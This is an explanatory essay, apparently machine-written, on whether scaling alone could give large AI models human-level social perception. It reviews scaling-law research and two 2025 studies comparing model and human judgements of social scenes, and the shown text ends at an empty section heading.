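# Can scaling alone give large AI models human-level social perception?

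## What social perception is, and what large models are trained to do

Social perception is working out what people are doing together, feeling, intending and believing from what we see, hear or read. For example, a man and a woman sit across a café table, and the woman has turned her chair and face toward the window. An observer at the next table sees how far apart they sit, how their bodies are angled, and that the man is looking at her but she is not looking at him. The observer will probably conclude that they came in together, that they are a couple rather than strangers sharing a table for lack of seats, that they were just arguing, and that she is upset. He may also think that she means to leave, and that the man, who has just picked up the menu again, believes the argument is over. The observer makes these judgments in a second or two, and some of them may be wrong.

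People now ask large AI models to make the same judgements from photographs, video and written descriptions. Whether scaling alone could make the models as good as people at this depends on which judgements we mean, how the models work, and what counts as "as good as people".

### Four abilities

An observer first detects visible cues: the distance between people, whether they face each other, and whether their movements fit together. *Seeing social interactions* (McMahon and Isik, 2023) calls these cues social primitives. One cue is rarely enough to identify an interaction, since strangers in a lift also stand close and sometimes face each other. So the observer must also judge whether two people are acting toward each other, and whether they are helping or hindering each other. McMahon and Isik describe an experiment that illustrates the step from cue to interaction. Researchers showed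 viewers two dancers only as moving points of light, then broke the coordination between the dancers' movements. Viewers stopped describing a dance and described pairs of drifting dots.

A further ability is inferring mental states, which psychologists call theory of mind. It involves attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using them to predict behaviour. An observer may see that the couple is fighting, but has to infer why they are fighting and what the man wrongly believes about it. The last ability is responding well. A waiter who has understood the situation correctly still has to decide whether to walk up with the dessert card.

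*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides "social cognition" into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. It limits "social perception" to reading faces, voices and posture. The term is also used more broadly to include theory of mind, and that sense suits the dispute about AI better, because people on both sides argue about beliefs and intentions as much as about faces.

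Researchers disagree about how far judging interactions depends on theory of mind. On one account, the observer runs a kind of simulation. He supposes that one person wants to help, works out what helping would look like, compares that with what he sees, and does the same for hindering. McMahon and Isik favour a simpler account, in which the visual system goes straight from visible features to "helping" without simulating anyone's goals. They limit the claim to interactions that unfold within about a second between people who are physically close, which excludes an exchange of text messages. Grossmann, replying in *Neurodevelopmental and evolutionary origins of processing social interactions*, grants that their account may well fit the adult brain. If it is right, a network that maps pictures to labels might judge many interactions correctly and still be unable to infer what the people in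 them believe.

To test any of this, researchers must turn scenes like the one in the café into numbers. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos, each rated by at least ten people on each of several scales. Some scales describe cues (how far apart the people are, how much they face each other), some describe the interaction (whether they act jointly, whether they communicate), and two describe the feeling of the scene (how pleasant, how intense). Raters did not judge what anyone in the video believed, so even a model that matched them on every scale would not have been tested on theory of mind.

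*Principles of Social Perception* (Santavirta, 2025) reports research in which 2,254 people judged 138 social features in film clips and still images. A statistical analysis reduced their judgements to eight basic dimensions. If this result holds up, a model has fewer independent things to get right than the 138 features suggest. However, the ratings do not show how people arrive at their judgements.

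### How the abilities develop in people

Children do not acquire the four abilities all at once. In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) showed 20 six-month-olds and 21 ten-month-olds pairs of human figures drawn in points of light, either facing and moving toward each other or back to back. They measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the skull. Areas toward the back and side of the brain responded more to the facing pairs, and the two age groups did not reliably differ. Only the ten-month-olds looked longer at the facing pairs than at the back-to-back pairs. The evidence from any single measuring point is weak, since the data there were less than three times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. The paper also cites earlier findings that six-month-olds can tell a helper from a hinderer,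 and one study that disagrees.

Signs of theory of mind appear in the brain later than signs of interaction perception. In *Early Neural Development of Social Interaction Perception*, Im, Shirahatti and Isik (2024) analysed brain scans of 122 children aged 3 to 12 and 33 adults who had watched a short silent animated film. They labelled each two-second segment by whether it contained a face, an interaction, or a character thinking about another character's thoughts or feelings. The interaction labels predicted activity in the relevant brain region even in three- and four-year-olds, while the labels for thinking about thoughts did so only from the age of seven. This difference may partly reflect noisy labels, which make a weak response harder to detect. The people who applied the labels agreed only 53% of the time on segments about thoughts, against 71% on interactions. A missing brain signal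 also doesn't prove that a child lacks the ability. Psychologists usually test the ability with a false-belief test, in which a child hears a story about someone who didn't see an object being moved, then says where that person thinks it is.

The adult brain, too, processes moving social scenes partly separately from recognising objects. Older textbooks describe two visual pathways, one along the underside of the brain for identifying objects and one along the top for locating and reaching for them. Pitcher and Ungerleider (2021), in *Evidence for a third visual pathway specialized for social perception*, proposed another along the side, which runs through motion-sensitive areas into a groove called the superior temporal sulcus. The best evidence comes from patients. Pitcher's (2025) commentary, *Neuropsychological evidence of a third visual pathway specialized for social perception*, describes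 a study by Prabhakar and colleagues of 108 people with local brain damage. Those with damage to the sulcus had trouble recognising moving facial expressions but did relatively well with still ones, and those with damage to the object pathway showed the reverse. Pitcher is judging support for his own proposal, but the pattern is hard to explain if a single mechanism recognises both moving and still expressions. Weiner and Gomez (2021), in *Third Visual Pathway, Anatomy, and Cognition across Species*, accept the pathway and argue that it does more than social perception.

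A person can lose the ability to perceive faces in photographs and largely keep the ability to perceive faces in motion, or the reverse. This is a reason not to treat a model's good score on photographs as evidence of how well it perceives moving faces, though it doesn't mean that a machine must have a separate pathway for them.

### How a large model is built and trained

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of layers that multiply and add them. Parameters are the numbers training adjusts in this arithmetic, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text.

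Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives each token an embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input internally. Each layer then adjusts every embedding based on the tokens that came before, so "bank" has a different embedding after "river" than after "savings". The network uses the last token's final embedding to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

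Training corrects those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "She turned away because she was", and the network gives the actual next word, "angry", a probability *p* of 0.05. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln *p*, or about 3.0. If the probability had been 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. A standard procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Developers repeat this step over an enormous body of text, and the resulting network can write fluently because it is good at continuing what people have written.

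The training text refers to people and feelings, even though the training procedure does not. A model can more easily continue a sentence about why someone left a table if its embeddings contain some information about who was angry with whom. This is why a system trained only to predict text can answer questions about emotions and beliefs at all.

A multimodal model is a large model that also takes images, audio or video as input. In a common design, one part of the network (the encoder) cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into an embedding of the same form as those for words. The language network then processes pictures and words together. Developers train the model on pictures that come with text. If a caption says "couple in a café" but leaves out where either person is looking, it provides only a weak training signal for gaze. Embedding can also lose information. Burnell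 and colleagues make this point about text, citing the trouble models have with spelling, and it also applies to pictures. If the encoder drops the few pixels that show the direction of an eye, no later layer can recover them from that picture.

After a model has learned to predict, developers train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, on people's preferences between two answers, or on tasks whose answers a program can check. This stage, called post-training, turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, and it most directly affects the ability to respond well. Once a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material they are currently given. The observer in the café, by contrast, might recognise the couple next week and recall how the evening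 went.

### What "general" and "human-level" could mean

A claim that a model has reached human level needs a comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine. A system that scores above the sample's median matches the typical person, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone. To count as "general", a system must reach the chosen threshold in all ten of the mental faculties they list, including social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and divides it into ten domains worth ten points each, none of them social. Theory of mind is one item under reasoning, and facial expressions fall under image recognition, so a high total would be weak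 evidence of how well a model could read the café scene.

Their results do show how uneven a single system can be. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Such a system might beat most adults on a written test about a quarrel, but a week later it would have no record of how the quarrel ended unless someone supplied one.

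Ability can be just as uneven within social perception. A hypothetical system might outperform 80% of adults at inferring beliefs from written stories, 55% at judging interactions in photographs, and 20% at following gaze in video. It would meet the median standard on the first two tasks but not the third, and fall far short of the best people on all three. The three figures average about 52%, just above the median. Burnell and colleagues ask for a score above the median in every faculty, but the simplest scoring method they mention, pooling the tasks within each faculty, would hide the system's weakness at following gaze.

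Many social judgements also have no correct answer to check against. Garcia and colleagues compare models with several people's average rating, and treat the agreement among those people as a rough upper limit for any model. But *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (2026) found that people use similar motion cues to decide whether two agents are interacting, while also differing in ways that remain stable for months. A model could therefore track the average more closely than a typical person does and still misread how a particular person sees things, which it often needs to know in a conversation.

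Tests cover only part of the social perception people use in daily life. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system in the setting where people will use it, and that an answer sometimes has to be quick as well as correct. A model that needed a minute to notice that a customer was upset could score perfectly on a test with photographs and still be too slow to work as a waiter. The most useful standard for the question of scale is the median adult. A model would have to match that adult on each of the four abilities separately, in ordinary settings as well as on tests, which is demanding even though most adults come close to it every day.

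Some researchers believe that scaling up current models will give them human-level social perception, though they disagree on whether "scaling" means only using more of the same data and computing power or also includes new kinds of data and further training. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, believe that human-level social perception needs a different kind of system.

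## What "scaling alone" includes and excludes

People who say that scale will be enough do not always mean the same kind of scaling. Developers can add parameters, train on more data (measured in tokens), or use more computation in training. They can also lengthen the context window, which is the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, or let the model compute for longer before it answers.

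A model can compute for longer only by writing more. A network of a given size does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts this at about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations on each token, whether the token is easy or hard. Asked about the couple in the café, the model could answer "arguing" straight away, or it could first write several hundred words about who is facing whom and who has picked up the menu, which would use hundreds of times more computation with the same parameters.

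### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its parameters, data or computation. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The error followed a power law, so multiplying the parameters, data or computation by a given factor always reduced the error by the same factor, as long as the other two were not in short supply. For example, doubling the parameters reduced the error by about 5%.

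The measured exponent for training computation was about 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation (2^20).

These figures describe the total error, in a formula with no lower limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, because text is never fully predictable. "She turned away because she was" might continue with "angry", "cold" or "late", and no predictor can always know which. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a term for this:

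L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the average error per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible error, which even a perfect predictor would have. The *N* term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the *D* term is the extra error from having too little training data. These two terms make up the reducible error, the only part that scaling can remove.

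Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants wrong because their fitting software stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted them again, which gave *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula now gives an error of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. This means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%, while a perfect predictor would give it about 16%.

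The reducible error falls much faster than the total. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put its exponent at 0.155 to 0.178, depending on whose constants they used. Ten times the computation then cuts the reducible error by 30 to 34%, and halving it takes about 50 to 90 times more computation, whereas an exponent of 0.05 would require about a million times more. The two results are compatible. When Pearce and Song generated artificial data from Hoffmann's formula for models as small as Kaplan's, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and fitted a curve with no lower limit, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's. An exponent of 0.05 for the total error therefore makes scaling look less effective than it is, because most of that error can't be removed.

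The two groups also disagreed about how to use more computation. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a standard reference point, and parameter count alone became a poor measure of scale.

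Researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Skaling* (2026), for instance, proposes a version that combines features of both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because the slope can differ between ranges or settings.

### Lower error and better skills

Developers can predict a model's error well in advance, but predicting what it will be able to do is harder. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

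By the corrected formula, for example, Gopher and Chinchilla should have errors of about 2.000 and 1.974, a difference of little more than 1%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, they scored 50.6% and 51.3%, while the best system trained specifically for that test had reached 83.2%. The gains were uneven because the error is an average over every token in the text, and only some tokens depend on what a person feels or believes, so a model can lower its average by getting better at legal phrases and chemical names. Both models are long out of date, but this explanation still applies.

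A skill can also keep improving after the prediction error levels off. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models to predict images and then trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even after the prediction error had come close to its minimum. The last small reductions in error may therefore matter a great deal for some tasks.

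The way researchers score answers can also make a steadily improving model seem to acquire an ability suddenly. Suppose an explanation of the quarrel counts as correct only if the model gets five facts right, each with the same independent probability. If that probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct explanations goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who looked only at the final scores might miss the steady improvement behind them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps arise this way, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, though they accepted that some jumps could be real.

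Du and colleagues disagreed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models by the probability given to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found that performance rose sharply only once the prediction error fell below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions whether partial credit measures the right thing. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Social judgements often have the same problem. An answer that attributes a belief to the wrong person is useless, even if it names the right people, room and object and has almost every word correct.

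In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. I would not read the 39% as a general rate, because it comes from one set of experiments and the pattern changed with the set-up. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. Another test seemed to have no trend only because the models' error levels were too similar.

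Predictions of a model's ability work best when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that a model's prediction error tracks its ability across changes in size and architecture, as long as developers do not change the data. This condition matters because some people who believe in scaling also want to change the data.

### The narrow and wide readings

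In the narrow sense, "scaling alone" means more parameters, more data of the same kind and more computation, with the architecture and training objective unchanged. The wide sense also includes new kinds of data, longer context, more computation per answer and further training, all on the same basic architecture. The following cases show where the two senses differ.

| Change to the model | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
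|---|---|---|
| Ten times more parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Video added to text | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on social tasks | No | Yes |
| A store of notes about people | No | Borderline |
| An added module for body position | No | No |
| A new objective for the first stage of training | No | No |

A model with ten times more parameters needs more layers or wider ones, so its architecture has strictly changed, but this hardly affects the error. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers had an error within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. The shortage of data matters more. If Chinchilla had ten times the parameters but the same training text, its reducible error would fall from 0.157 to 0.112, according to the formula. Even with unlimited parameters, 0.075 would remain without more text.

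Adding video changes the kind of data, so it falls outside the narrow reading, but it need not change much else. Henighan and colleagues took about 100 hours of video from the web, used a separate network to turn each frame into 256 tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the next token. The reducible error again fell along a power law. However, each kind of data has its own minimum error, which scaling cannot reduce. Their billion-parameter models were close to perfect at predicting photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, but nobody can see where a person is looking at that resolution. A model can therefore learn nearly everything in its data and still lack information that any observer in the café would have.

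Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model produces answers, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely, so the objective is no longer to predict the next token. A developer might reward a model for correctly guessing what its partner in a conversation believes. The wide reading still covers reinforcement learning, because it is further training of a network that has already learned by prediction. A critic could fairly reply that if the reward produced the skill, it is odd to credit scaling.

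Giving a model a store of notes doesn't change its network. Software saves a sentence such as "the couple at table four argued about moving" and puts it back into the context window when the couple returns. I think the store is an addition to scaling, because no increase in the size of the network or its window would produce it, although defenders of scale can say that the model is just reading more text. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise call systems that look up text an "orthogonal approach" to improving language models, but they add that looking up text can effectively enlarge the training data. If a model succeeds at a task only when it has notes, scale alone was not enough.

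Whether adding information about body position counts as scaling depends on how the model gets it. If developers train the same network on videos labelled with the positions of people's joints, they are adding a new kind of data, which counts as scaling on the wide reading. But if they attach a separate program that calculates the positions and passes them to the network, they are adding a part built for one purpose. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" advises against hand-made solutions of this kind, in favour of general methods that use more computation.

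A new objective for the first stage of training does not count as scaling alone under either reading, even if the resulting network is enormous. LeCun's proposed JEPA, for example, predicts an abstract representation of missing or future input. If a trillion-parameter JEPA eventually reached human-level social perception, scale would have helped, but LeCun would still have been right that the method had to change.

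The narrow reading is a definite claim that experimenters can test by increasing scale and holding everything else fixed. The wide reading is closer to what developers do, but it is much harder to refute, because whenever a model fails, someone can say that it needed different data or another round of training. To make the wide reading testable, its proponents have to state which data and training will be enough before the results are in.

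### Three kinds of memory

When people say that models need "more memory", they can mean more parameters, a longer context window or persistent memory. The parameters hold what a model learned in training, such as that couples quarrel and that a chair turned away can be a sign of a quarrel. A larger model can store more of this general knowledge, which both readings of "scaling alone" include. But if the parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, it cannot add to them what happened to this couple on Tuesday.

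The context window can include it if someone supplies a record. Kaplan and colleagues used windows of 1,024 tokens for most of their models, less than two pages of text. Developers have since made windows far longer, which counts as scaling under the wide reading. A transformer relates each token to the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows as the window fills.

Persistent memory is information that a system keeps and updates across separate encounters. A long window does not provide this updating. Suppose the woman says in March that she is moving abroad and in May that she has decided to stay. If the window contains both conversations, the model has to work out each time which statement is still true. A system with good persistent memory would have changed its record in May. Tests of whether models can remember people need to separate persistent memory from the use of a long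 window, since a test that supplies a complete transcript measures only how well a model uses its window.

### Why the leading models do not test the narrow reading

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) is a clean test of scaling alone. It compared 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of training text, varying only the amount of computation used in training and how it was divided between parameters and data. The models predicted people's survey answers and choices. As computation increased, error fell steadily on all three groups of tasks, though not on every task within them. Such a controlled comparison takes a lot of computation, so even the largest training run used only about one six-thousandth as much as DeepMind had used for Chinchilla four years earlier.

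Evidence about larger models had to come from 35 that other developers had released, with up to 70 billion parameters. These differed in training data and methods as well as size. One of them, Yi 1.5, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 106 tokens per parameter, roughly five times Chinchilla's ratio. It makes sense to train a small model for this long because it costs less to run. Longer training can also make a newer model better than an older one without making it larger.

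The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are even further from a controlled comparison. Their developers kept investing in the first, predictive stage of training, but also added images and audio, used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and had models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Many of the resulting products can search the web, run programs or consult saved notes. Ziems and colleagues do not expect the amount of computation in the first stage to predict how well reasoning models, or models with retrieval and tools, will do at their tasks.

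Suppose a new model answers 80% of questions about photographed scenes correctly, and its predecessor answered 60%. If the new model has more parameters, has seen more video, has had more reinforcement learning and writes longer answers, the 20-point gain could come from any of these. Outside researchers can sometimes limit how much a model writes, or compare several sizes from one family. They usually cannot retrain a leading model without the video, and companies seldom publish the size or training data of their leading models.

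Success by such a model is therefore weak evidence for the narrow reading, but better evidence for the wide one if the model did not depend on notes or special modules. Failure, such as being unable to follow a person's gaze, is more informative because these improvements give the model more help than the narrow reading allows. It still does not rule out that a larger model would succeed.

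## Judging social scenes: two studies with opposite conclusions

In 2025 two research groups tested how well AI models judge social scenes and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single model rated film scenes more reliably than one person does. Garcia and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested more than 350 models on short everyday videos and found that all of them did worse than people on social judgements. Both sets of results can be right, because the groups tested different models in different ways and compared them with different human standards.

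### Film scenes

The first group, based in Turku, Finland, used 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and averaging about ten seconds, and took two stills from each. For comparison, they reused the human ratings mentioned earlier, in which 2,254 people judged 138 social features, from "sitting" and "crying" to "morally righteous". Each person rated six to eight features on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", and every feature of every scene received ten ratings. The analysis covers 136 of the features, leaving out coughing and vomiting because no rater saw either.

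Despite the "GPT-4V" in the title, the published results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The researchers sent it each picture with instructions similar to those people had received, and asked it to rate every feature at once from 0 to 100. The model couldn't take video directly, so for each clip they sent eight evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. They repeated this five times and averaged the ratings. GPT-4.1 refused every time to rate 17 pictures and 6 clips, most of which showed sex.

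For each feature, Santavirta and colleagues correlated the model's ratings with the average of the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The model's correlation averaged 0.74 on both stills and clips. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else who rated the same scenes at 0.59 on stills and 0.66 on clips. The model did better than a typical individual on 130 of the 136 features in stills and on 116 in clips.

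On clips, the model scored clearly below an individual person for talking, yelling and whispering, probably because a transcript records words but not loudness. Its lowest score on clips was 0.27, for "ignoring someone". The observer in the café makes this judgement about the woman who has turned to the window. It depends on noticing that one person tries to get a response and another doesn't give it, which is easy to miss in eight frames. The model also tended to give lower ratings than people did when a feature was only faintly present.

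Santavirta and colleagues then tested whether the features were related to each other in the same way in the model's ratings as in people's. For example, if people who seem friendly in a scene also tend to seem playful to human raters, the model's ratings should show the same link. The model's pattern of links between features correlated with the human pattern at 0.89 for stills and 0.87 for clips, although the human ratings had some finer structure that the model's lacked.

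The Turku group also had brain scans of 97 people who had watched 96 film clips, most of them from the same set. For each feature, they looked for places in the brain where activity rose and fell with its rating, first using the human ratings and then the model's. The two maps correlated at 0.92 on average, though for "feeling lonely" only 4% of the places found with the model's ratings at the strictest threshold also appeared on the human map. The overall match is useful to neuroscientists, who could pay about $100 for the model's ratings instead of more than $10,000 for human ones, but it adds little evidence about the model, because similar ratings will produce similar brain maps. Santavirta and colleagues caution that the match does not mean GPT-4.1 processes scenes as the brain does.

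### Everyday clips

The Johns Hopkins researchers fed each network the 250 three-second clips described earlier and recorded its embeddings, without asking it any questions. They then fitted a formula that predicted the average human rating of a clip as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. They used 200 of the clips to choose the weights and the layer of the network that worked best, and tested the formula on the other 50. A high score means that a simple formula can extract social information, such as whether two people are acting jointly, from the network's embeddings.

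The set included 348 image models, 8 video models and about 20 language models. Garcia and colleagues gave the image models seven frames from each clip and averaged the resulting embeddings. They gave the language models captions, because those models can't process video. To get the captions, they asked 150 people to describe "the actions and interactions of the people in the video" in a sentence, and collected at least five per clip.

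The scores below are for the image model and the language model with the best overall averages. The image model is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, and the language model is a small network called MiniLM. The scores are imprecise because there were only 50 test clips. A correlation of 0.60, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.75, so small differences mean little.

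| What people rated | CLIP, from frames | MiniLM, from human captions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Intensity | 0.39 | 0.68 |

CLIP did well at judging where people are and which way they face, but much worse at judging whether they are doing something together. The wider set of models shows a similar pattern. An image model best predicted each spatial rating, while a language model best predicted each action, social or emotional rating. On average, language models clearly beat image models at predicting joint action, pleasantness and intensity, but their advantage for communication was too small to be reliable. Video models did better than image models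 on communication, pleasantness and intensity, but they too fell short of the agreement among people.

The language models' scores do not show that they perceive social scenes better than image models do, because they work from descriptions written by people. Someone who writes "a man pleads with a woman who has turned away" has already worked out what the two are doing, and the language model only has to keep that information in its embedding. Its score therefore depends partly on human perception. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to describe interactions may have helped further, and they find it surprising that the language models did not do better still.

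They also altered the captions to see which words mattered. Scrambling the word order made no reliable difference for six of the eight ratings. Removing the verbs hurt predictions of communication, but removing the nouns did not. A word such as "talking" may be enough to predict that people will rate a clip high on communication. For most of these ratings, then, a model could score well without representing who did what to whom.

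The researchers also used the embeddings to predict brain activity in four people who had watched the clips. The captions helped little, and video models did best in several regions along the side of the brain, including those that respond to motion and to bodies. The models that did best overall still reached correlations of only about 0.3 in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove involved in social perception, compared with nearly 0.6 in a region that responds to places. Part of this difference may come from the brain data, because a set of hand-picked features also reached only 0.26 to 0.29 in the sulcus. No model matched people on both the ratings and the brain responses.

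### Averaging and the noise ceiling

In University of Turku's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans* (2025), a press release about the film study, Santavirta says that ChatGPT's evaluations "could be trusted even more than those made by a single person". He adds that several people together are still more accurate. To see what this comparison means, suppose that every scene has a true average rating, the one we would get by asking everybody, and that each rater gives this value plus some random error. Let *S* be the variance of the true averages across scenes, which measures how much the scenes really differ, and *N* the variance of one rater's errors. The correlation between one rater and the true average is then

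r = √(S / (S + N))

If the errors vary as much as the scenes do, *N* equals *S* and the correlation for a single rating is √(1/2), or about 0.71. Averaging five such ratings partly cancels their errors, which cuts the error variance to *N*/5 and raises the correlation to √(1/1.2), or about 0.91. A machine exactly as error-prone as a person would therefore seem to outperform that person easily if we asked the machine five times and the person once.

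This example assumes that errors have the same variance for everyone, are unrelated to the true value, and are independent of one another. The last assumption is doubtful for five runs of the same model. If GPT-4.1 always mistakes a turned back for shyness, averaging five runs will not remove that error. If half of the error variance is shared by all the runs and the other half is independent, the mean of five runs correlates with the true average at about 0.79 instead of 0.91. Santavirta and colleagues found that averaging raised the model's agreement with people, but that the gain levelled off after a few runs, as we would expect if some errors are shared. Averaging therefore explains part of the model's lead over individuals, though probably less than the simple example suggests.

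The human ratings contain errors too, which limits how closely even a perfect model can match them. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is the highest agreement any model could be expected to reach, given how much people disagree. If *N* equals *S* and the researchers compare a model with the average of ten people's ratings, a model that always gave the true average would reach √(1/1.1), or about 0.95.

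The film study's figures fit this simple picture quite well. For clips, if *N* is about 1.05 times *S*, the formula gives the measured correlation of 0.66 between one person and the average of nine others. It also predicts a correlation of 0.83 between the averages of two groups of five, close to the measured 0.81. People disagreed more about stills, so *N* has to be about 1.5 times *S*. The formula then predicts 0.77 for two groups of five, close to the measured 0.75.

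Santavirta and colleagues compared that 0.75 with the model's 0.74 and concluded that on stills the model was about as reliable as the average of five people. But they correlated the model's ratings with the average of ten people, and each group of five's ratings with the average of only five others. An average of five is noisier than an average of ten, which lowers the correlation. Measured against the average of ten people, a group of five should reach about 0.82 on stills and 0.86 on clips. By the same reasoning, the model's averaged ratings were about as reliable as those of two or three people on stills, and of one or two people on clips. These estimates are rough because they start from averages over 136 very different features, but they still put the model slightly ahead of one person, which is a strong result for a system that nobody trained specifically for this task.

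### Why the conclusions differ

On film clips, one person reached 0.66, the model reached 0.74, and a perfect model would have reached about 0.95. The model was therefore as good as a person, but it did not capture everything that people agree on. Santavirta and colleagues mainly asked whether a model is as good as a person, while Garcia and colleagues asked whether it captures everything that people agree on, with agreement among their raters as the ceiling. Some of the gap that Garcia and colleagues report would also separate an individual person from the average.

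The models also differed greatly. GPT-4.1 combines vision and language in one system and learned from an enormous amount of text about what people do to each other. Most of the Johns Hopkins models were image networks trained for tasks such as naming objects, which rarely requires a network to represent whether two people are cooperating. The newest language models in that study were embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn text into numbers and do not answer questions.

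Asking a model a question and fitting a formula to its embeddings also test different things. Fitting a formula helps the network somewhat, because the 200 training clips show how human ratings relate to its embeddings. However, the formula can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding, and 200 clips are few when each embedding contains several thousand numbers. A network might contain information about joint action that the formula can't extract. A model that answers in words can use all its layers to combine information from a clip, but its answer also depends on whether it interprets "compliant" as the researchers do.

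The film scenes probably gave GPT-4.1 advantages that the everyday clips did not. Directors light, frame and cut scenes to help the audience understand them, and actors make feelings visible. The film clips were also longer, and the model received the dialogue. Its training text probably included plot summaries of some of these films, which could help it if it recognised a scene.

A second study by the Johns Hopkins group shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected more than 56,000 judgements of which of three clips was least like the other two. They compared the judgements on 200 of the same 250 clips with the embeddings of similar networks. Embeddings of human captions explained 17.0% of the variation in people's judgements, image embeddings 13.4% and video embeddings 12.7%. One half of the human data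 explained only 25.2% of the variation in the other half, so the captions captured about two thirds of what could be predicted, and the image and video embeddings about half. Garcia and Isik write that current models "perform well in approximating human judgments". However, people may judge similarity partly by features that have little to do with interaction. The best single predictor among the human ratings was how intimate a scene seemed, and this largely reflected whether there were children in it.

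Neither group gave GPT-4.1 the everyday clips and compared its individual answers with those of individual people. That experiment would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scenes. Until someone does it, the film study is better evidence of what a 2025 model can do. The Johns Hopkins study better supports the claim that recognising objects and layouts does not by itself enable a model to judge interactions. Garcia and colleagues suggest building models that explicitly represent people, objects and their relations over time. Other researchers have tried adding information about body position or fine-tuning on human judgements.

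### What the studies can and cannot say about size

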